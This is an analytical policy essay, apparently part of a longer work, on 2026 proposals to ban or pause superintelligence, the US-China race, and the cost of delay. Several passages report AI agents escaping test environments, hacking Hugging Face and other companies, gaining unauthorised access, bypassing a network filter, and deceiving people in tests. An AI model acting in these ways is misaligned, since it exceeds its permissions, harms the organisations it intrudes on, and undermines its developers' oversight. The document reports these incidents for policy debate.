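Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares both belong to MIRI, which produced the draft treaty. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a ban on AI development today "would not need to be particularly invasive", because a leading AI system takes an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. They add that governments already restrict nuclear and chemical weapons without watching everyone, and that one more ban would make little difference to governments' power. They concede that if chips and algorithms keep improving, people may be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop in ten years, so they propose stopping now.

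Yudkowsky and Soares are right if dangerous AI requires a large data centre. Inspectors would then deal with companies and buildings, and a household with a few games consoles would notice nothing, since sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts. Inspecting all of them would be expensive, but it would not require a camera around every neck. The examples Goertzel and Gillis gave, however, were molecular machines, gene therapy, printed guns and personal computers, which a small group or a single person might make or misuse.

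Their argument applies much better if ordinary computers become able to run dangerous training. There would then be hundreds of millions of suitable computers, and a government that wanted to prevent every violation would have to control what people ran on them. It might require every machine to have software that reports to the authorities, and ban machines without it. Someone who believed that one violation could kill everybody would have a strong reason to accept this. These controls might still fail, for the reason Goertzel gave, so a halt could be both repressive and ineffective.

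The draft treaty would also police knowledge from the first day, which is a different kind of burden. Even if officials tracked all 70,000 people who attend AI conferences, that would be fewer than one person in 100,000 worldwide, but those people would lose a good deal of freedom. A mathematician could not publish a faster way to train a general-purpose model, and a professor could not teach it. The interviews and employment checks would also cover people who had left the field, whereas athletes no longer have to file whereabouts reports once they retire. These rules would amount to censorship and close supervision of one profession, but would fall far short of a police state.

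Yudkowsky and Soares's page covers the hardware side of a ban much better than the research side. They compare limits on AI research with controls on nuclear technology, but an algorithm is far easier to copy than uranium, as Joy said of ideas in general. If the research restrictions gradually failed, governments would come under pressure to lower the chip limit and monitor more people. Scher and colleagues already mention a possible reduction from 16 H100-equivalents to eight. The claim that a halt needs repression is therefore weak for a treaty's early years and stronger for a halt of several decades, unless the research restrictions work well or the danger passes.

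### Abuse of power and the risk of war

Even a limited system gives officials powers they could misuse. A government that decides which research is too dangerous could use the rule against a critic or a commercial rival, and one that has gathered the country's AI chips into a few buildings can easily cut off an opponent's access to them. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal authority, international oversight and openness as safeguards. These would work better in a country with independent courts than in China, where the same officials would supervise researchers and handle their complaints. A Chinese whistleblower would probably have to leave the country before the treaty's promise of asylum could help.

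Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is more likely to end in tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. The comparison is fair, because doing nothing also endangers liberty. But it applies only if someone can control a superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues think developers are not on course to learn how. The comparison also gives no reason to expect that governments would give up their new powers when the halt ended.

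Enforcement would begin with trade sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. If those failed or there was no time for them, a member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions" if it had credible evidence that a state was developing superintelligence. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to explain it publicly and stop once the threat was over. It could not use the action to take territory or change a government. The other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression.

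Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. They cite the computer virus that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A nuclear-armed state outside the treaty would not have promised to tolerate an attack, and might respond to the bombing of a data centre as it would to any other act of war. Each member state would judge for itself whether its evidence was credible. The Council would review an attack only afterwards, and if it needed consensus to condemn one, the United States and China could each block their own condemnation.

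Mistakes are likely because small data centres look much like other buildings. Suppose that a country has 3,000 buildings that use power much as a small AI facility does, and that one of them hides a forbidden project. A screening method that catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the others would produce about 60 false alarms and probably one true one, so each flagged building would have less than a 2% chance of hiding the project. The treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so checking every flagged building would take about three years unless other evidence narrowed the list. A government that feared superintelligence within months might attack before the inspections were finished, much as the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

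A frightened government might also attack a rival's data centres if there were no treaty. Regular inspections under a treaty could prevent that by showing the rival was not cheating. The treaty's effect on the risk of war would depend heavily on how much the two powers trusted the inspections. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders who suspected a hidden project might one day have to choose between relying on the treaty and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

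## The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain

In October 2025, a month before MIRI's researchers published their draft treaty, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, released a short statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supported building it. The statement did not specify an enforcer or a penalty. The signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

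Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026 (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives the next day as H.R. 10538. Sanders had announced the bill on 3 September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

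The sponsors' main evidence is a series of accidents. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error. Sanders's office adds that the leading companies had promised to pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, but that none has taken meaningful steps to do so.

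Sanders also argued in The Atlantic that the leaders of AI companies take their goals from transhumanism, according to Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026). He quoted Sam Altman's 2017 view that people had begun to merge with machines and that this was probably the best outcome available. This is evidence about motives, but a company that wanted only profit might build the same systems.

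### A permanent ban and a temporary pause

The bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would prohibit anyone in the United States from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing such a system. The ban has no end date, though a later Congress could repeal it. The 2025 statement, by contrast, set conditions for lifting its prohibition.

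The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the temporary pause covers any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered system, including by fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on new examples). Companies also could not release covered systems that they had not released before the pause began.

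The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its safety rules, so its length would depend on hiring. The department would have to recruit many of its specialists from the companies it regulates, which can pay far more. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who disliked the pause might weaken it through the head of the department, who would adjust the threshold every year.

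After the pause, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release. Officials could inspect models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, change it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders and Casar also wanted the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

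### Would GPT-6 Astra be legal?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on the day Sanders announced the bill. Astra would almost certainly fall under the pause. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023, and a flagship model three years newer very probably took at least half as many. Customers could presumably keep using the released version, but OpenAI could not improve it. Read literally, the ban on modifying models would even stop the company from repairing a dangerous flaw, unless the law made an exception.

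It is less clear whether the permanent ban would cover Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios. Under the summary of 3 September, the ban would have covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. If Brockman was right, that wording would have covered Astra. The bill that Sanders introduced three weeks later covers only systems that surpass people in most domains, so a system that merely equals them would be lawful.

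Much still depends on which people a court would use for comparison, because a model can answer most written questions better than an average adult and still make mistakes that no specialist would make. The result also depends on how officials divide human ability into domains, since they could count mathematics as one domain or as twenty. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* makes a similar point about how hard it is to decide when broad improvement becomes unacceptable. Under the second definition, officials would have to rely on narrower tests, such as tests of hacking or long-term planning, because nobody can safely test whether a model could disempower humanity.

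Astra is more likely to fall under another rule. Casar said the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Researchers have repeatedly found language models deceiving people in tests, so a strict reading would ban most leading models already on sale. A milder reading is also possible because Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign that officials would watch for.

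Astra would thus be subject to the pause, probably outside the main definition of superintelligence, and possibly illegal under the rule on precursors. This leaves a lot of doubt about how the law would treat the best-known product of its most obvious target. The MIRI draft's compute thresholds avoid most of this doubt, but they also forbid many harmless models.

### Who could go to prison

Company decision-makers and people acting on their own could face fines and up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations of certain provisions. The law could bar other offenders from the AI industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved. The sponsors also proposed a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve.

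The compute threshold keeps most people from accidentally breaking the rules on training. At the speed assumed in the calculations for the draft treaty, 1,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10^25 operations. Few people outside large organisations could afford that.

Fine-tuning a model takes much less computation than training one. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and published the weights. A graduate student who rented a few dozen chips to fine-tune a copy to translate Welsh would be modifying a covered system. Prosecutors would probably ignore the student, even if this were one of the breaches that carry a prison term, but a criminal law should not rely on that. Congress could allow small amounts of further training, as the MIRI draft does.

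Sanders and Casar compare the 20-year maximum with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is roughly right for one offence, since federal law sets the same maximum for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear programme. However, the Atomic Energy Act sets a minimum of 25 years for taking part in making an atomic weapon without authority, so the bill is lenient by that standard. But the Act punishes people who act knowingly, while the bill would also punish people who recklessly ignored a risk. An atomic bomb is also much easier to recognise than a machine that surpasses people in most domains, and American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids.

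Most of the bill's other powers resemble ordinary regulation of dangerous work, such as licensing and inspecting nuclear reactors or approving drugs before they are sold. The bill would not require officials to monitor the public. Its prohibitions cover building, acquiring and distributing systems, whereas the MIRI draft would also stop people from publishing or teaching some research. The bill therefore gives little support to the claim that a halt needs a police state, at least while dangerous training takes a large data centre. The main threat to liberty is the combination of unclear definitions and long prison sentences, with a maximum at least twice as long as Britain's for cloning or China's for implanting an edited embryo.

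### Alex Sobel's bill in Britain

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill in the British Parliament in September 2026. It too would prohibit developing superintelligence. It is a private member's bill, meaning that he proposed it without the government. The government controls most Commons debating time, so such bills rarely become law unless ministers support them or at least let them through.

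Britain has more experience than the United States of regulating controversial research by statute, for example on cloning and human embryos, but a British ban on superintelligence would reach fewer of the leading developers than an American one. The most important developer it would reach is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. If only Britain passed a ban, Google could move the forbidden work to California. A similar law in both countries would prevent that move.

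### Congress after the midterms

Neither chamber had voted on the American bill by 2 December 2026, when Sanders called AI a national emergency in a speech to the Senate. The speech had no legal effect, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Senate bill had not moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September. Bills that have not passed expire at the end of each Congress, and Sanders plans to introduce his again in January.

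The sponsors will then be in a better position. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican Congress, but Democrats won both chambers in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants Democrats to put the ban and the pause at the top of their agenda from the first day. Sanders should return as chairman of the Senate's health and labour committee, where he can hold hearings on AI, but his last bill went to a different committee. The larger obstacle is President Trump, whose Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, so such a law is unlikely before 2029 unless he changes his mind.

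Some employees of AI companies support the bill even though it could end their work. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that people should not be "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

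Others share the concern about superintelligence but oppose a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted something "more measured". OpenAI has proposed raising the permitted level of intelligence gradually as safety methods improve, which is incompatible with a permanent ban. Others in the industry object to a domestic pause without an international agreement, or fear it would make America less competitive.

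Polls show wide concern about AI but are much weaker evidence of support for a ban. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Sanders told the Senate that 81% think Congress does too little to regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He also cited the midterms, in which voters approved 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centres. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills, and many of those voters may have no view on superintelligence.

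The most relevant survey comes from the Future of Life Institute, an interested party. It questioned 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025, and 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. That figure combines supporters of a permanent ban with people who would accept a long pause. It does not show how many would still agree after hearing about prison terms or delayed medical treatments.

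### What a delay would cost people now alive

If superintelligence would cure most diseases and stop ageing, some people would die during a ban who would otherwise have lived. Max More made this objection to relinquishment in 2000. Bostrom developed it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, nearly all of whom will die within a century if nothing changes.

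In the simplest version of the calculation, people have about 40 more years to live on average. Superintelligence might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. Building it would then give people a longer life expectancy than a permanent ban, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

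A temporary pause must be judged differently because people can still build superintelligence afterwards. About 0.7% of the world's population, or nearly 60 million people, die each year. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, and only people now alive count, a year's delay means that 0.7% of those people die. The delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by at least roughly 0.7 percentage points.

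The exact figure is a little lower, since some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Let m be the share of people who die each year, r the chance that superintelligence kills everyone if developers build it now, and d the amount by which a year's delay reduces that chance. Building now saves a share 1 − r of people on average, and waiting saves (1 − m)(1 − r + d). Waiting is better if

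d > m(1 − r) ÷ (1 − m)

The table lists the smallest cut in risk, in percentage points, that would justify each longer delay, using the same reasoning and an m of 0.7%.

| Risk if built now | 1 year | 2 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.67 | 1.3 | impossible | impossible |
| 20% | 0.56 | 1.1 | 5.8 | 12.1 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.71 | 3.6 | 7.5 |

"Impossible" means more people would die because of the delay than it would save, even if it removed the whole risk. Sanders cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within a few decades. At 20%, a two-year pause would have to bring the risk below about 19%, which seems achievable if safety researchers use the time well. Even removing the whole risk could not justify a wait of more than about 32 years. The true limit is shorter because people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age.

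These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence saved only half of the people who would otherwise die, the break-even for a year's delay would halve. It would fall further if superintelligence cured diseases but did not slow ageing. Most people who die in a given year are old and might gain only ten years from a cure, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. Measured in years of life, the break-even would then be about 0.18 percentage points.

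Counting future generations makes the largest difference. If a hundred people will live in the future for every person alive today, and their lives count equally, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by only about 0.007 percentage points. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if all possible future lives count, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. The advice to hurry therefore depends mainly on whose lives one counts, which evidence about AI can't settle.

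The calculation also assumes that delay makes superintelligence safer. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. In many of his models, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because safety work is more productive on a system close to the dangerous one. The sponsors' pause would start immediately, whatever stage developers had reached, though if Brockman is right about Astra, they may already be close to that capability. More seriously, the bar on fine-tuning could stop safety researchers from experimenting with the largest models, since many methods of removing dangerous behaviour involve further training. The pause would then cause the same delay but reduce the risk by less.

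### Medical AI during the pause

The sponsors reply that useful AI would continue. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hopes for "medical breakthroughs". Sanders acknowledges the value of AI in science and health care, and told the Senate he is "not a Luddite".

They are right about specialised systems, which fall below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 3 × 10^21 operations, thousands of times fewer than the threshold. ESM3, a much larger protein model from 2024, took about 10^24. Even DeepSeek's V3, a general-purpose model that can answer medical questions, would be below the threshold. Laboratories could keep building systems like these, and doctors could keep using the large models already on sale.

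The claim is weaker for new general-purpose models, which scientists use to write programs, read papers and plan experiments. A hospital could not fine-tune a covered model on its own records, and nobody could release a better one until the new department was ready. The rule on precursors might also stop some biology models, even small ones, because a system that can design a virus for gene therapy might also help design a harmful one.

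Continued work on narrow AI reduces the harm from a delay only to the extent that it saves people whom superintelligence would have saved. If it saved a quarter of them, the simple break-even would fall from 0.7 to about 0.5 points a year. No existing medical system comes close to saving that share. Better capacity for drug trials may reduce the harm more. A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to reach patients, and much of that time goes to trials that no computer can yet replace. If researchers could use a pause to improve hospitals' capacity to run trials, treatments might arrive less than a year late for each year of delay. Otherwise every later treatment would be delayed by the full length of the pause, and the people harmed would be those who died just before the treatments arrived.

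## The 2026 calls to slow AI and the objection about China

On 28 July 2026, nearly two months before Sanders introduced his bill, 1,224 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government for help in slowing down. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger thezvi reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and stresses that the signatories are asking for preparation rather than a slowdown now.

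Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives signed too, including Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that some signatories agreed on little beyond the text. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked reaction. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. The letter is good evidence that many insiders want to be able to slow down, but weak evidence of how many would do it today.

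### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face and had hacked a second company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The pauses that summer were partial. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios's reporting from August describe a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare OpenAI's latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to external cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training environments.

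OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent in training bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for the company's most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

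None of these pauses bound other developers, and some rivals kept working. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast discussion from September, describes the Chinese developers Zhipu and Moonshot as "turning the crank". But it is hard to tell whether anyone gained ground, because two weeks is a small fraction of a lead that researchers can measure only to within several months, and OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

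### Amodei's essay and its critics

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

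Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He wrote that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

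Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump refused. He said "whoever wins AI wins", and later that month told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead over China at a year or more and did not want to lose it.

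Other critics distrusted the source of the warning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and writes that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai had already noted that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI in June, within days of reportedly filing for a public offering. A leading company may well profit from a slowdown that holds everyone in place. This is a reason to want outside enforcement, although Amodei's warning could still be correct.

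Beijing reacted with hostility, but there is little evidence that it formally rejected the proposal. Alberto attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi Jinping. The longer attack he quotes comes from the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. That attack suggests considerable official suspicion, but it does not commit the Chinese government to any particular policy.

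In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, pace frontier development, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

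Trump and Xi met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general, so its "SI" agreements are not specifically about systems that surpass humans.

| Meeting | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, September | A dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November; a channel for reporting incidents | Trump: no slowdown |
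| Shenzhen, November | More communication on AI's safety risks; AI to remain under human control (Chinese account) | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent: humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI |

The September commitments appear in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's government also announced the channel and the dialogue. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to disclose.

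Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention these exchanges, the dialogue or the channel. It reports only that Xi called for human control and better communication on safety. The broadcaster VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the military understanding Bessent described afterwards.

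In these texts and the officials' remarks, neither government agreed to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Shenzhen talks produced no major breakthrough and took place days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The race as a game

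To model the objection about China as a game, suppose that two countries each choose to slow down or race. If one leads in AI, it gets 100 points and the other gets none. If they are level, each gets 50. If either builds an uncontrolled superintelligence, both lose D points. The chance of this disaster is zero if both slow down, 15% if one races and 20% if both do. The second racer adds little danger because one careless developer is enough to cause the disaster. All these numbers are illustrative.

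If D is 100, the harm from a disaster equals the value of the lead. The payoffs are then as follows, with the American payoff first.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 50, 50 | −15, 85 |
| US races | 85, −15 | 30, 30 |

If China slows, the United States gets 85 by racing and 50 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 30 by racing and −15 by slowing. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 30, although each would get 50 if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma to which Axios compares the companies' position. It also puts Vinge's argument from competition into numbers.

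The result depends on the size of D. Against a rival that slows down, racing pays only if

100 − 0.15D > 50, so D < 333

Against a rival that races, it pays only if

50 − 0.2D > −0.15D, so D < 1,000

| Cost of disaster (D) | Both slow | US races alone | US slows alone | Both race | Best choice for the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 85 | −15 | 30 | Race, whatever China does |
| 600 | 50 | 10 | −90 | −70 | Do what China does |
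| 1,200 | 50 | −80 | −180 | −190 | Slow, whatever China does |

When D is 600, neither country wants to race alone, but each will race if it expects the other to. When D is 1,200, even a country certain that its rival is racing does better by staying out, because by joining it would gain 50 points from drawing level but lose 60 to the added danger. Much of the disagreement over racing is about how large D is. People who fear that superintelligence would kill everyone put it very high, while people who expect accidents no worse than a large cyberattack put it low.

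*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that finds similar outcomes, plus one in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The game above gives that result if the two governments judge the danger differently. If Washington puts D at 1,200 and Beijing at 100, the United States slows down and China races. China would stop racing once its estimate of D rose above 333. In the preprint, too, the sprint ends when the laggard takes the danger more seriously, while cutting its chip supply does not end it. The incident channel therefore matters more than its vague terms suggest, since reports of accidents might change Beijing's estimate.

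Official talk of winning, by contrast, encourages racing. Bessent said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. If the lead is worth 300 points instead of 100, racing remains the best choice until D reaches 1,000.

Inspections can also change the answer without changing anyone's view of the danger. Return to the first table, where D is 100, and suppose that inspectors catch a secret racer with probability q, early enough for the other country to start racing too. The cheat then expects

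30q + 85(1 − q)

and gets 50 by complying. Cheating stops paying when q is above about 64%. Inspectors could therefore miss a third of violations and still make compliance worthwhile, as long as both governments believed in that detection rate and a late discovery did not cost the honest side everything. With a larger D, even less reliable inspections would do. But the game treats each country as a single player with fixed goals, whereas a company might break the rules against its government's wishes.

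### Six months against a lead of four to seven

Suppose that the United States stopped improving its models for six months and China did not. If L is the American lead in months and s is the fraction of their former speed that Chinese developers keep, then the lead at the end is

L − 6s

The table uses leads of four and seven months, which fall within the range in the chapter on chips. It also includes a nine-month lead, because ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months for models that American companies use internally before releasing them. A negative figure means China is ahead.

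| Lead at the start | China keeps its full pace | Three-quarters | Half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 7 months | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 9 months | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

The United States could therefore lose its lead during a six-month pause, but only if the lead is at the low end and Chinese developers keep more than two-thirds of their pace. On Trump's own estimate of at least a year, the United States would still be at least six months ahead afterward. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. On his figures, the United States would at worst be level with China when the pause ended.

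A longer delay is harder to defend. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two of safety research. Delaying American progress by a year, whether by stopping or by going more slowly for longer, would shorten the American lead by a year if China kept its pace. With a seven-month lead, American developers could stop for a year and stay ahead only if Chinese developers slowed to less than about 58% of their former speed.

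Losing the lead for two months would also matter less if the United States could win it back. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. The American companies would still have most of that advantage when they resumed. A short Chinese lead would be decisive only if something irreversible happened during it, such as an intelligence explosion. People who expect that have reason to fear second place, but also to set D very high.

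### Whether Chinese developers would keep their pace

ChinaTalk doubts that they would. IFP calculates that a sixteenfold advantage in computing power should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but the measured lead is about half that. It attributes roughly 6.5 months of the difference to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. ChinaTalk uses the broader term "drafting", after cyclists who save effort by riding behind others. Chinese companies can also copy published methods, steal secrets, and buy training data a few months after American companies do, for much less.

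There is direct evidence of large-scale distillation. In September Anthropic said Alibaba was behind a campaign of 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, which targeted software engineering among other things. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in drawing attention to copying, and the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved a Chinese model. IFP's figure of 6.5 months rests partly on experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model, and ChinaTalk acknowledges that such evidence is scarce.

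If the estimate is roughly right, the type of slowdown makes a large difference. Suppose American companies keep training but release each new model six months later. Chinese developers would then get it six months later too, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen. The delay would give testers more time, but the companies' internal models would advance as fast as before.

A limit on computing power would cost some of the lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so on IFP's figures each doubling is worth

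13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months

If American developers used only half their computing power, they would eventually lose about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China to regulate its companies. *America First*, a post in the newsletter mtslive, likewise notes that the supposed need for global coordination rests on the premise that China might otherwise overtake the United States.

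There are two reasons for caution. Chinese developers could keep learning from the American models already released, so their progress might not slow until they had nearly caught up. A pause in America might also persuade the Chinese government to spend much more on AI, which would push s above the range in the table.

### Whether Beijing would race or hold its companies back

Supporters of racing usually assume that China would exploit any American pause. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an article in the newsletter Dossier, argues that fear of AI has not spread in China as it has in the United States, so a pacing agreement would amount to unilateral disarmament. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a reasonable precedent for this worry. The *Global Times* article suggests that Beijing would at first see an American proposal as a trick, especially if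 it came with tighter chip controls. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to slow American companies while also restricting China's access to chips and preventing it from copying American models.

But the Chinese government has restrained its own scientists and companies before. It made implanting edited embryos a crime after He Jiankui's experiment, and it restricted imports of American chips that its AI developers wanted. These decisions show that it will sometimes accept slower progress for control or self-sufficiency. Neither required it to give up a technology it thought might decide the balance of power, so they are weak evidence of how it would treat superintelligence. Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI is also compatible with racing, because a government can try to build AI it can control before its rivals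 do.

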